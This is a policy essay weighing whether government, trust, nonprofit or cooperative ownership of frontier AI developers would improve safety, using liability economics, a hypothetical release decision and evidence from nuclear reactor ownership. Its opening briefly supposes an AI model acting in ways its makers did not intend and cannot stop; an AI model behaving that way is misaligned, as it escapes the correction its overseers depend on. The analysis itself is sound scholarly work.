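# Would Public or Cooperative Ownership Make Frontier AI Developers Safer?

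## What owning a frontier AI developer means, and who owns them now

Frontier developers are the companies and public bodies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models, or models close to them. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Their models write software, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Many of the people who build these models think the models could do great damage, either because someone uses one to break into computer networks or make a weapon, or because one acts in ways its makers did not intend and cannot stop.

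Training frontier models is expensive, and investors have paid for most of it. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, the largest such sale ever. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a new OpenAI funding round in the same month.

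The main worry about investor ownership is that the desire for a return will lead a company to release a model before anybody knows whether it is safe. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) recall that the founders of both companies had a version of this worry, fearing what companies like Google and Meta would do with the technology. They argue that the market then turned OpenAI and Anthropic into companies of the same kind. Schneier and Sanders want the US government to take over the two firms if investors give up on them. Other people have proposed trusts, caps on profit, cooperatives and public shareholdings, which do not all change the same aspect of ownership.

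### Control and profit

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann, in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), defines a firm's owners as the people who hold both control rights and the residual claim. Control rights are the power to appoint and dismiss the people who run an organisation and to decide matters that its contracts leave open. The residual claim is the right to whatever income or value is left after staff, suppliers, lenders, the tax office and everyone else have been paid.

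Control rights matter for safety because most of the hard safety decisions in AI concern situations that nobody foresaw in enough detail to cover in a contract. A developer can sign a five-year agreement that fixes the price of its computing power, but not one that settles what to do if, a week before a launch, a tester finds that the new model gives unusually good advice on growing a pathogen. Whoever holds the control rights either makes that decision or picks the person who does.

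An ordinary share carries both a vote and a slice of the company's value, but a company can issue shares that separate the two. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public offering, describes two such classes. A company owned by Anthropic's co-founders receives a single "Class F" share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally and no right to any money. "Class N" shares, held mostly by Anthropic's business partners, have the same claim on value as the shares on public sale but no vote, except where the law requires one.

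A reform can therefore transfer one of these rights without the other. A government that took a tenth of a developer's shares without votes would receive a tenth of the gains but have no say in the developer's decisions. If it took only the votes, it could have a lot of influence over those decisions but would have no financial stake in how they turned out.

### The forms an owner can take

In an investor-owned company, the people who supply the capital hold both rights, usually in proportion to what they put in. They also have limited liability, which means they can lose no more than they invested, however much damage the company causes.

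A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' interests. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty is weaker than a duty to put the public purpose first. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue to enforce it, so the other people whose interests the directors must consider cannot sue if the directors fail to do so.

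A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to those who control it, so strictly speaking it has no residual claimant. It can still own a business, as the OpenAI Foundation owns part of OpenAI.

In a capped-profit company, investors' returns stop at a fixed multiple of their investment and the rest goes to a nonprofit. OpenAI introduced the term to AI in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Investors can still have very large claims under such caps. The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake* reports that Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, claimed roughly 49% of OpenAI's profits under the old arrangement. OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025. Its page *Our structure* says that every stockholder now has conventional stock that rises with the value of the business.

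A purpose trust holds control rights to protect a company's mission and has no claim on the company's profit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the leading example among AI developers. It elects and removes a majority of the directors through a class of stock that pays nothing.

A state-owned enterprise is a business whose controlling owner is a government, so taxpayers receive the gains and very often bear the losses. A cooperative is a business controlled by its workers, customers or member firms, usually with one vote each. It normally divides any surplus according to how much members work or buy rather than how much capital they supplied. No frontier developer is a cooperative today.

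### Owning and regulating

A government can stop a developer without owning it. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company switched ChatGPT off in Italy for about four weeks. The Italian state had no shares in OpenAI, and neither did the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who negotiated with the company for nearly a year over its 2025 reorganisation. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, credits those talks with several changes to the plan.

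Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, describes governing as setting rules for the use of systems and resources, enforcing those rules, and settling disputes. On this account, a regulator mostly changes a firm's incentives rather than controlling it absolutely. Bad conduct can bring fines and damages, while good conduct can bring legal protection or easier access to markets.

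A regulator's rule binds every developer in the jurisdiction, including rivals of the one that caused the trouble, but the regulator normally has to write the rule and then find a violation before it can act. An owner can act on a suspicion about a test result, without a rule or proof, but its instructions bind only its own firm. A government can be both regulator and owner, as many are with power stations.

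Ball also lists safeguards for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. They include checking training data for security weaknesses, researching how to keep models under control, making models resistant to manipulation, watching for illicit use, and giving models to the government for testing before release. Ball would have private bodies, under government oversight, certify developers who meet a high standard of care, and would protect those developers from lawsuits over what their customers do with the models. The same list could also be used to argue for public ownership, on the grounds that if only insiders can do the work, the public should choose the insiders. The two positions differ over whether an outside reward, such as protection from lawsuits, can influence work that outsiders can barely see, and if it can, who owns the developer matters less.

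### The decisions an owner could change

Ownership affects safety only if it changes someone's decisions, and four decisions matter most. The first is how long to test a model before releasing it, when each extra week means lost sales and perhaps a lost lead over competitors. The second is whether to delay or withhold the model if the tests go badly. The third is how much to spend on security, especially on protecting the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run a copy. The fourth is what to tell the authorities and the public about dangers and accidents.

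Control rights can cover some of these decisions and not others, so someone can have the right to stop a launch without the right to run the company day to day. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, an assessment by campaigners who had followed the reorganisation closely, notes that the OpenAI Foundation has approval rights over safety and security decisions at the business it controls and can halt the release of a model.

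Disclosure depends partly on ownership too, because a company that sells shares to the public must publish far more than a private one, though what it publishes is not always candid about danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the document treated existential risk briefly, played the danger down, and was written to sound as much as possible like a normal company's filing. A firm with shares to sell has an obvious reason to write that way.

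The safety incentive is what a decision-maker gains or loses by being more careful. It may be stronger or weaker than the outcome suggests. A public laboratory with no interest in profit may still secure its servers poorly, and a reckless company may be lucky for years. Luck makes it hard to judge developers by their records. Suppose that each release carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster for a careful developer and a one-in-two-hundred chance for a careless one. After ten releases each, the careful developer has a 99% chance of a clean record and the careless one has a 95% chance, so their records would almost certainly look the same despite the fivefold difference in risk. Older industries have decades of inspections, violations and injuries on file, so they are a better place to look for the effect of ownership on outcomes, provided that the lesson carries over.

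### Who owns the developers in late 2026

As of early December 2026, control and profit at eight developers were in these hands:

| Developer | Legal form | Who holds control | Who holds the residual claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation, not listed on a stock exchange | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, which appoints all the directors | The Foundation, Microsoft, staff and other investors |
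| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, listed on Nasdaq since November 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most directors, and the co-founders, who have 50.1% of the general vote | Holders of its ordinary shares, voting and non-voting |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, a subsidiary of the listed company Alphabet | Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through shares with extra votes | Alphabet's shareholders |
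| Meta | Listed investor-owned company | Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes | Meta's shareholders |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a listed investor-owned company | Elon Musk | SpaceX's shareholders |
| DeepSeek (China) | Private investor-owned company | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng | Liang and the other shareholders |
| Alibaba, maker of the Qwen models (China) | Listed investor-owned company | The Alibaba Partnership, a group of senior managers with the right to nominate most of the board | Alibaba's shareholders |
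| Swiss AI Initiative, maker of the Apertus models | Programme of two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL | The Swiss federal government, which appoints the universities' presidents | Nobody |

Ordinary outside shareholders cannot simply elect the board at any of the seven companies. Founders or managers have kept that power at most of them. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) places Anthropic's shares in the same tradition, with the New York Times as a further precedent. Anthropic's trust is unusual, but it may be weaker than the table suggests because, on Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule it.

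Shareholders mostly lack the votes to force a reluctant management to cut corners. If investors do push these companies towards risk, the most likely way is through the companies' need for their money. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. The difference has to come from customers or investors, and either group can withhold its money. A fall in the stock price also puts pressure on founders and staff who own stock, without anyone having to outvote them.

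OpenAI is controlled by a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, which has a large financial interest in the company's share price. When the reorganisation closed in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the business, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Share sales since then have probably lowered those percentages, but they do not affect the Foundation's power to appoint and replace directors, which rests on special voting rights and not on the size of its stake. The Foundation's interest was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Its grants for the year came to about $41 million. Unlike a purpose trust with no economic rights, the Foundation gains as an institution when a launch goes well.

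OpenAI's owners may yet include the general public. The company filed for a stock market listing in June 2026, but in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled one out for the year. Revell (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*, reported that Altman said OpenAI wanted to put safety and alignment (getting models to do what people intend) first. If that was his real reason, it would be an admission that the type of owner matters. It is hard to be sure, because Schneier and Sanders had already described a slump in AI-related shares in August, and a falling market is reason enough to put off a sale.

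Formal ownership is a poor guide to how much power the state has over the Chinese companies. Since August 2023, China has required developers of public chatbots that could sway opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The authorities can therefore hold back a product from DeepSeek or Alibaba without a seat on either company's board.

Public AI developers already exist, and Schneier and Sanders cite examples in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore. The Swiss programme released its Apertus models in September 2025 and opened their training data and methods to inspection. But Apertus was well behind the leading commercial models at release, and its makers are not frontier developers by the strict definition. Nobody has yet seen how a government behaves when it owns a frontier developer with rivals close behind and a dangerous model ready to release.

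## The argument that different owners would take fewer risks

People who want to change the ownership of frontier developers often argue that profit makes companies reckless and that somebody other than investors should therefore own them. Written out in full, the argument has six premises.

1. An AI accident could harm outsiders by more than the company responsible can pay.
2. Owners who live on profit therefore want less caution than society does.
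3. The proposed owners, such as a government, a nonprofit or a purpose trust, would want more.
4. What owners want reaches the people who decide.
5. The arrangement survives when large sums are at stake.
6. One careful developer lowers the total risk even if its rivals change nothing.

### A release decision in numbers

A hypothetical company worth $300bn has finished training a model and can either release it now or spend some months on more tests. Waiting would cost the owners $10bn but cut the chance of an accident from 3% to 1%. An accident would do $1,000bn of damage.

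Investors cannot lose more than the $300bn the company is worth. For them, removing two percentage points of risk saves 2% of $300bn, or $6bn, which is less than the $10bn cost of waiting, so they would release the model. Society would save 2% of $1,000bn, or $20bn, so it would wait.

Suppose the public holds half the shares and decides whether to release or wait. Waiting loses it $5bn. If the accident happens and the company pays its victims all it is worth, the public loses $150bn of shares, and $700bn of damage goes uncompensated. Cutting the risk of that loss by two percentage points is worth 2% of $850bn, or $17bn, so the public waits. Officials would release only if they valued the lead over other developers, or over another country, at more than $12bn.

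In this example, control matters much more than share ownership. If the public controlled the developer but owned no shares, it would lose nothing by waiting and would avoid $14bn of expected damage, so it would have slightly more reason to wait than it had with half the shares. Investors who kept control but gave up half the shares to the public would still release the model, because their cost of waiting and their saving from it would both halve, leaving the cost larger.

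The example simplifies by treating the owners' $10bn as society's cost too. Rivals would pick up some of the lost sales, so those are not a loss to society as a whole. But customers usually get more from a new product than they pay for it, so delay also imposes a cost on them that the company's accounts don't show. If the full cost of waiting exceeded $20bn, releasing the product would be better for society too. More caution is better only up to a point, and the argument for new owners depends on the assumption that investors stop short of it.

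### Accidents that cost more than the company has

Limited liability caps the investors' loss at $300bn. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) lists several benefits of the rule from earlier research, including that shareholders can monitor a company less closely and spread their money over many companies. But when damage exceeds what a company is worth, the victims bear the rest.

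Lawyers call a person or company judgment-proof if it cannot pay what a court orders it to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modelled how this affects the care people take. Somebody with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm has no more reason to be careful than if the harm were $30,000, since either accident would take everything they have. In Shavell's model, care costs x, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as care rises. If an accident does harm of L, the best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. A risk-neutral company with assets of y, where y is smaller than L, minimises x + p(x)y instead, so it takes less care, or none if its assets are small enough.

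Shavell distinguishes two mistakes such a company can make. A power company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage when it should have built something else. It might then spend too little on running the plant safely. The equivalent mistakes for a frontier developer are training a dangerous model in the first place and releasing it too soon.

The size of the problem depends on liability law. The example above assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than due care. Shavell shows that this gives a stronger incentive, because taking enough care removes the liability. Suppose a court would count waiting as due care. The investors then face an expected loss of $9bn (3% of $300bn) if they release, and a $10bn cost of delay but no liability if they wait.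 They still release, but by a small margin. A company worth a little over $333bn would wait, whereas under strict liability it would have to be worth more than $500bn.

The leading developers may not be judgment-proof. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which of them could survive a liability of $20bn, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay easily. Many start-ups plausibly could not, and OpenAI, then worth $300bn, was a doubtful case. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, had expected judgment-proofness to be the industry's main problem and was surprised to find that it was not. Those valuations are now badly out of date, and a higher value can change the answer. If the company in the example were worth $1,250bn, it could pay for all the damage, so its investors would have as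 much to lose as society and would wait.

I would not push this objection too far, though.

The $20bn figure is the most insurers will cover, but a pandemic that began with a model's advice could cost more than any company is worth. A higher share price also tends to make delay more expensive. In the example, waiting costs a thirtieth of the company's value, so a company worth $1,250bn would lose about $42bn by waiting. Its investors would not accept that loss to save $20bn.

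Nuclear power offers a precedent for harm on this scale. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the industry's liability at the insurance available to it. The cap helps victims get some money quickly but doesn't limit the damage a meltdown can do. To test the first premise for AI, one would compare estimated losses from particular accidents with the assets a court could seize. Existing insurance policies already offer some suggestive evidence. According to Trout, they almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which leaves the economy largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

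Even if the premise is true, a government could fix liability without changing who owns the companies. Shavell's remedies include compulsory insurance, a minimum level of assets, making shareholders or parent companies pay, direct safety regulation, and criminal penalties. Each has a weakness. Shavell (2005) explains in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that compulsory insurance makes companies more careful when insurers can observe how much care they take, and less careful when insurers cannot. Asset requirements can shut out companies that ought to be allowed to operate. Regulation is limited by what the regulator knows, and a company that obeys every rule still does not pay for the remaining risk, so it may take on too much dangerous work.

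These remedies look much better suited to accidents that cause tens of billions of dollars in damage than to the worst ones. In the example, a $20bn policy would cover less than 3% of the $700bn that goes unpaid.

### Do investors really want less caution?

Akey and Appel tested whether owners respond to limited liability as the theory predicts. In 1998 the US Supreme Court, in *United States v. Bestfoods*, narrowed the circumstances in which a parent company must pay to clean up pollution left by an insolvent subsidiary. The ruling gave parents more protection in some parts of the country but changed little in others, where courts had already applied a narrow rule. Akey and Appel compared plants in the two groups, including plants with the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals.

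Over the next five years, the plants whose parents had gained protection released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They also cut the pollution control they built into production by 15–17%. They did not produce more, so the extra pollution seems to have come from less care rather than more production. The effect was strongest at subsidiaries in weak financial health, where a parent's protection matters most. This is good evidence that owners' exposure to loss affects care, but the effect was modest, and routine pollution is very different from a rare catastrophe.

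A company can also be rich enough to pay for harm and still expect to get away with it. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, studied DuPont, which emitted the toxic chemical PFOA for six decades while lawsuits, regulators and concern for its reputation failed to stop it. An earlier version of the paper drew on internal documents disclosed at trial and concluded that polluting had been the best choice for shareholders, even allowing for expected legal costs. The main reason was the long delay between emitting the chemical and paying for it. If the $300bn loss in the release example came twenty years later, investors who discounted the future at 7% a year would count it as about $78bn today, and waiting would save them only $1.6bn. So the second premise can be true even if the first is false.

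Investors do have reasons to be careful. An accident can drive away customers and destroy years of future profit, and in nuclear power the losses from a shutdown made plant owners careful. Trout distinguishes accidents that hurt customers from accidents that hurt other people. A company whose chatbot invents facts loses business, so competition pushes it to fix the problem. But preventing a very rare disaster that would mostly hurt non-customers brings in few customers. Trout cites reports of leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, or running them only after release.

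Shareholders with money spread across the whole economy might also lose money on their other investments if there were an accident. In the example, they would have reason to wait if those investments would lose more than $200bn in uncompensated damage. But the founders who hold the votes at many developers probably have much of their wealth in a single company. A cleaner test would be an AI version of the *Bestfoods* ruling, a change in liability law that affected some developers but not others.

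### Whether a public owner would want more

The best-known economic model of public and private ownership comes from *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997). The paper examines when a government should run a service itself or pay a contractor, with prisons as its main example. A contract can specify how many meals prisoners get, but it cannot cover every situation in which a guard might use force.

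In the model, a manager can put effort into cutting costs, which also lowers quality, or into improving quality. No contract can specify either in advance. A private contractor can cut costs without approval, and it keeps all the savings while ignoring the lost quality, which harms the government. If it finds a way to improve quality, it has to bargain with the government for payment and receives half the value. A public manager needs the government's approval for both kinds of change, so the lost quality counts in the decision. But the manager gets at most half the benefit of a good idea, and less if the government could carry it out with someone else.

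Write e for effort on cutting costs, c(e) for the money saved and b(e) for the quality lost. Write i for effort on improvements and β(i) for their value. The letter λ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gains that the government could not obtain without this particular manager. Each manager keeps working until one more unit of effort brings in exactly one more unit of benefit:

| | Cutting costs | Improving quality |
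|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private owner | c′(e) = 1 | ½ β′(i) = 1 |
| Public owner | ½ λ [c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 | ½ λ β′(i) = 1 |

In the model, the private contractor cuts costs too much, because it doesn't take into account the marginal loss of quality, b′(e), and it invests too little in improvement. The public manager does too little of both. Private provision is therefore always cheaper, but its quality can be higher or lower than that of public provision.

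Public ownership is better when two conditions hold. The first is that cutting costs does nearly as much damage to quality as it saves in money. The second is that improvements matter little, or that public managers have about as much reason to pursue them as private ones. Hart and colleagues thought prisons probably met both conditions, though their evidence was thin. In Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff over fifteen months, against 21 and 51 at two state prisons, but the prisons may have recorded injuries differently.

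Frontier AI easily meets the first condition. In the release example, skipping the tests saves $10bn and adds $20bn of expected damage. This is worse than any trade in the model, where cutting costs never does more harm than it saves. The second condition is a problem because new ideas matter a great deal in AI, including ideas for making models safer. Hart and colleagues similarly favoured private firms for weapons design because innovation is valuable there and a government can specify how a weapon must perform. They favoured public control of the armed forces, however, because a government that suspects a general of treason can dismiss the general at once, whereas with a private army it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, which might come too late.

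A frontier developer does both sorts of work. Inventing an AI model is a bit like designing a weapon, while deciding what to do with one that has tested badly is more like deciding how to use a weapon. The theoretical model therefore supports public control over release and security better than it supports public ownership of the whole laboratory.

The model may be too favorable to private developers in one respect. In the model, the government is the customer and will pay for better quality. But few customers will pay an AI company extra to protect strangers, so a private developer's stronger drive to innovate may go mostly into improvements that customers notice.

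The model's basic version also assumes that officials want what society wants, which is the third premise's weakest point. A government may care mainly about its own citizens. If half of the uncompensated damage fell abroad, the government in the release example would avoid $10bn in domestic losses by waiting, and would release the AI model if it valued the lead at more than $5bn. Politicians may also want prestige, jobs or military strength.

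Other proposed owners have their own reasons to hurry. A nonprofit that cared only about its endowment would make the same choice as an investor, because a smaller stake reduces the cost of caution and the saving from it in the same proportion. A cooperative's members might gain from an early release while outsiders bore most of the risk. A cap on investors' returns changes their choice only if they expect to reach the cap. Testing the premise requires looking at what such owners did when safety conflicted with their other goals.

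### From the owner to the decision

Even if a new owner wanted more caution, the people running the developer might not. Trout thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20bn, or even $80bn, in cash in case of a major accident, because the leaders of these companies believe they are in a race to build a technology that will decide humanity's future. If that is right, changing who receives the profits would do little to slow them down.

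An owner with control rights can replace the managers, but first it has to find out what they are doing. Hart and colleagues describe a private detention centre in New Jersey where the US immigration service had officials on site. The contractor told its guards not to share information with them, and the service failed to act on breaches of contract that it could have pursued. A riot broke out at the centre in June 1995. A ministry that owned a frontier developer would probably depend even more on its staff for information, since few outsiders could interpret the test results.

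One way for owners to make managers more cautious is to change their pay incentives. In Akey and Appel's study, the rise in pollution came mainly from companies where executive pay rewarded volatility. But Trout also notes that managers who stay for only a few years have little reason to prevent very rare accidents. Ministers often leave just as quickly. The most useful evidence would be records of disagreements between owners and managers about a launch, including whose view prevailed.

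In the release example, a trust that made the company wait would leave investors $4bn worse off, after allowing for the risk they avoided. That loss would give them a reason to weaken the trust, and every similar decision would give them another. The people who would have suffered the $14bn of uncompensated damage are scattered and mostly unaware of it, so they are unlikely to defend the trust as strongly. OpenAI's removal of its profit caps in 2025 shows that such terms can change.

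Public ownership is not permanent either. Hart and colleagues show that a corrupt politician may prefer to privatise a service even when public ownership would be better. A private owner can expect a share of the gains from future bargaining and will pay a bribe to get it, while a public manager whom the government can replace has little to offer. But politicians who want to hand out jobs as patronage may keep a service public for too long. Neither motive has much to do with safety. Testing the fifth premise requires following an organisation through funding rounds, changes of government and offers to buy it, as well as reading its founding documents.

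### One careful developer among several

The last premise concerns the other developers. Suppose there are eight, each with an independent 3% chance of causing an accident. The chance of at least one accident is about 21.6%. If one developer lowers its own chance to 1% by taking more care, the total falls to 20.0%. But that improvement would disappear if the extra care delayed the developer and the other seven hurried to take advantage, raising their chances to 3.3% each. Researchers use models of the race between developers to study when rivals would react like this.

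A careful developer might also make its rivals safer. Trout argues that companies spend too little on exploratory safety research because the costs come early and competitors can copy the results. An owner that did not need to earn a return could pay for the research and give it away. A developer that showed a precaution to be cheap and practical might also make it harder for rivals to defend leaving it out in court. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owners negligent for not having a working radio receiver, even though most tugboats lacked one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could save.

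Cooperation between the existing companies may achieve more. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint testing, shared accident reports and agreed pauses could reduce risk more than separate improvements at each company. Fear of competition law discourages this, since an agreement to pause might look like an agreement to restrict output. Felstead wants the US government to clarify what it would allow. OpenAI's charter goes further on paper, promising that OpenAI will stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first.

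A single careful developer could do far more good than the eight-company sum suggests if rivals kept promises like that, but it could do none if they treated its caution as a chance to get ahead. Evidence on how long rivals tested their models before and after one developer announced a delay would help show which is closer to the truth.

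## State and private owners in nuclear power

Nuclear power has a long accident record, which frontier AI is too new to have, and both governments and private companies have owned reactors for decades. In both industries, a severe accident can cost far more than the owner can pay. Nuclear power therefore offers a test of the premises that owners who depend on profit want too little caution and that public owners would want more.

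### The sale of half the US reactors

Until the late 1990s, utilities owned every commercial reactor in the United States. State commissions usually set a utility's prices high enough to cover its costs and pay a return on its investment, so it earned about the same whether its reactor ran well or badly. Many states then opened electricity generation to competition. Between 1999 and 2007, utilities sold 48 reactors, almost half the national total, to independent power producers, which sell electricity at market prices.

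The new owners generated more electricity from the reactors. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) found that operating performance rose by 10%, mainly because outages became shorter. A 2011 draft of the paper valued the extra electricity at about $2.5bn a year and estimated that each sold reactor ran for 13 or 14 more days a year. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) confirmed the increase with more years of data.

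Some policymakers had feared that companies seeking this money would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this using difference-in-differences, which compares the change at the sold reactors with the change at the unsold ones over the same years. If emergency shutdowns fell by a third at both groups, for example, the estimated effect of the sales would be zero. Hausman also adjusted for differences in plant size and technology.

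Her four measures of safety were fires, workers' radiation doses, initiating events (unplanned power changes that point to a malfunction), and the more serious enforcement actions by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors. All four fell at the sold plants relative to plants that weren't sold, even though the sold plants were running for longer.

The evidence for an improvement is weaker than this sounds. Unsafe events are rare, and Hausman describes the estimates as noisy. In the 2011 version of the paper, Hausman concluded only that safety did not get worse and sometimes got better. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) redid the analysis of initiating events, correcting what they considered errors in data and method. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded.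 Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*.

In their draft, Davis and Wolfram separately count scrams, the sudden automatic shutdowns that a reactor's safety systems trigger. There were 831 in the eleven years to 2009. Scrams fell by about 30% after a sale, but there was roughly a 9% chance of a change that large if the sales had no effect. The data were precise enough to make an increase of more than 5% unlikely. Together, these studies give fairly good evidence that the sales did not make routine safety worse, but only weak evidence that they improved it.

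These measures can change for reasons other than safety. Workers receive much of their radiation dose during refuelling and maintenance, so shorter outages could reduce it even if nobody takes more care. The number of enforcement actions depends partly on how strict the regulator is. Incident counts may also depend on how candid the people running the plant are. In France, plant managers themselves declare safety events to the authorities (Bizet 2017), so a count can rise because the plant has become more dangerous or because its managers are reporting more honestly.

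### Why profit did not make the plants less safe

A nuclear plant is expensive to build and cheap to run. Davis and Wolfram calculate that a typical plant with two reactors earns about $120,000 an hour when it is running, nearly all of it profit. A month's closure therefore costs an independent producer about $86m, whereas a traditional utility could usually recover the cost of replacement power from its customers.

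A fault that might hurt people can also close the plant, because the regulator can stop the reactor if the owner does not. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed closed for about two years. Hausman suggests that the new owners improved maintenance and management to avoid losing income from shutdowns.

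Hausman gives three caveats to this result, all of which matter for AI. One is that she could not observe the risk of a catastrophe and had to assume that it moves with the number of smaller incidents. The absence of a meltdown at the sold plants is only weak evidence that the risk did not rise. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) reports an NRC estimate that a reactor had a 0.03% chance of a core meltdown each year. At that rate, 48 reactors would have an 87% chance of running for ten years without a meltdown. If new owners had doubled the risk, the chance would still have been 75%.

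The mechanism also needs a strong regulator, because an owner with limited liability does not bear the full cost of a disaster. Besides a regulator, nuclear operators had a joint body that inspected their plants. The mechanism is weaker when a plant is about to close, because its owner has little future income to protect and may skip repairs.

In 1979 a reactor at the investor-owned Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partially melted down. Dubin and Rothwell point out that the utility may have lost more than the public did. It arranged to borrow up to $412m to buy replacement power and faced a clean-up bill of about $1bn, while state regulators stopped it from charging customers for a return on the closed plant. An owner who foresaw such an accident would have had good reason to prevent it out of self-interest. The Chernobyl accident seven years later did enormous damage outside the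 plant, and the prospect of losing a reactor would have been far too small an incentive to prevent it.

Dubin and Rothwell also modelled how quickly a utility would install new safety equipment that the NRC required without setting a deadline. Under the law at the time, each reactor's owner would pay up to $5m towards the damage from an accident anywhere in the industry. In the model, a typical owner waited 3.8 years to install the equipment. Raising the payment to $65m shortened the wait only to about 3.6 years, but also giving owners who installed the equipment 30% off that payment cut the wait to 1.65 years.

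### What the sales did not test

Hausman's study covers reactor sales between mostly investor-owned companies, so it does not compare public and private ownership. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* describes the sellers as regulated, investor-owned utilities. Most of the buyers were investor-owned too, including large companies such as Exelon and Entergy. The abstract of the 2011 version can be misread because it describes "public utilities" selling reactors to "private, independent power producers". A public utility is a company that serves the public, and most American ones belong to investors.

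The sales mainly changed how the owner earned its money. Before the sales, customers received most of the gain from a well-run reactor through lower prices and paid most of the cost of a badly run one. Afterwards, the gains and losses went to shareholders. Investors already had the control rights, and the sales gave them a much fuller residual claim.

The result still counts against a simple version of the second premise. A stronger profit motive did not visibly make these plants more dangerous, because an unsafe plant was likely to lose money. But the result does not show that investors run reactors more safely than governments do.

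### Comparisons that include state-owned plants

*Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) comes closer to that question. Benson studied 552 reactors around the world between 1970 and 2017, classing each as mainly public or mainly private. He compared their availability, the share of its full potential output that a reactor could supply, controlling for age, fixed differences between reactors, and trends over time.

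Among reactors run by traditional utilities, private ownership had no detectable effect on availability. The estimated increase was 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.6 points. In the United States and Canada alone, the private advantage was about 6.5 points, but Benson does not find this figure very credible. It rests on only three plants that moved from public to private control. Two are in New York, and the third is in Ontario, where a private partnership leases the plant from the province, which still owns it.

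Competition seemed to matter more in North America. State-owned reactors there gained about 11 points, and private reactors about 7, when governments separated them from the rest of the utility and made them sell into a competitive market. These estimates also depend on a small number of plants, and Benson's preliminary attempts to correct for how governments chose which plants to reform pointed to smaller effects, possibly none. Outside North America, the gains were modest or absent.

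Benson also cites a study of coal plants in India. Several states moved their plants from the public utilities that ran the whole electricity system to autonomous companies that the states still owned. Forced outages fell by 25%, and the plants were available 10% more of the time.

The usual explanation is the soft budget constraint, the expectation that someone, usually the state, will cover an organisation's losses. The costs of a failing plant can be hidden in the accounts of a large utility, whereas the managers of a separate company have to explain its own accounts. The Indian result suggests that a government can make its plants more reliable without selling them, if it holds managers responsible for the results.

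But reliability is only a rough guide to safety. Between 2009 and 2018, South Korea's state-owned reactors lost 1.5% of their potential output to unplanned problems within the plant's control, compared with 4.6% worldwide and 1.9% in the United States. Midway through that period, Korean investigators discovered that suppliers had been forging safety certificates for parts in those reactors.

### When the owner was its own regulator

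The Atomic Energy Commission, a US federal agency, made the country's nuclear weapons, paid for research on civilian reactors, and encouraged utilities to build them, and it also decided whether those reactors were safe. By the early 1970s, many critics in and outside Congress thought that the agency's enthusiasm for reactors was weakening its safety rules. At hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973, some of the government's own experts doubted that the systems would work as the agency assumed.

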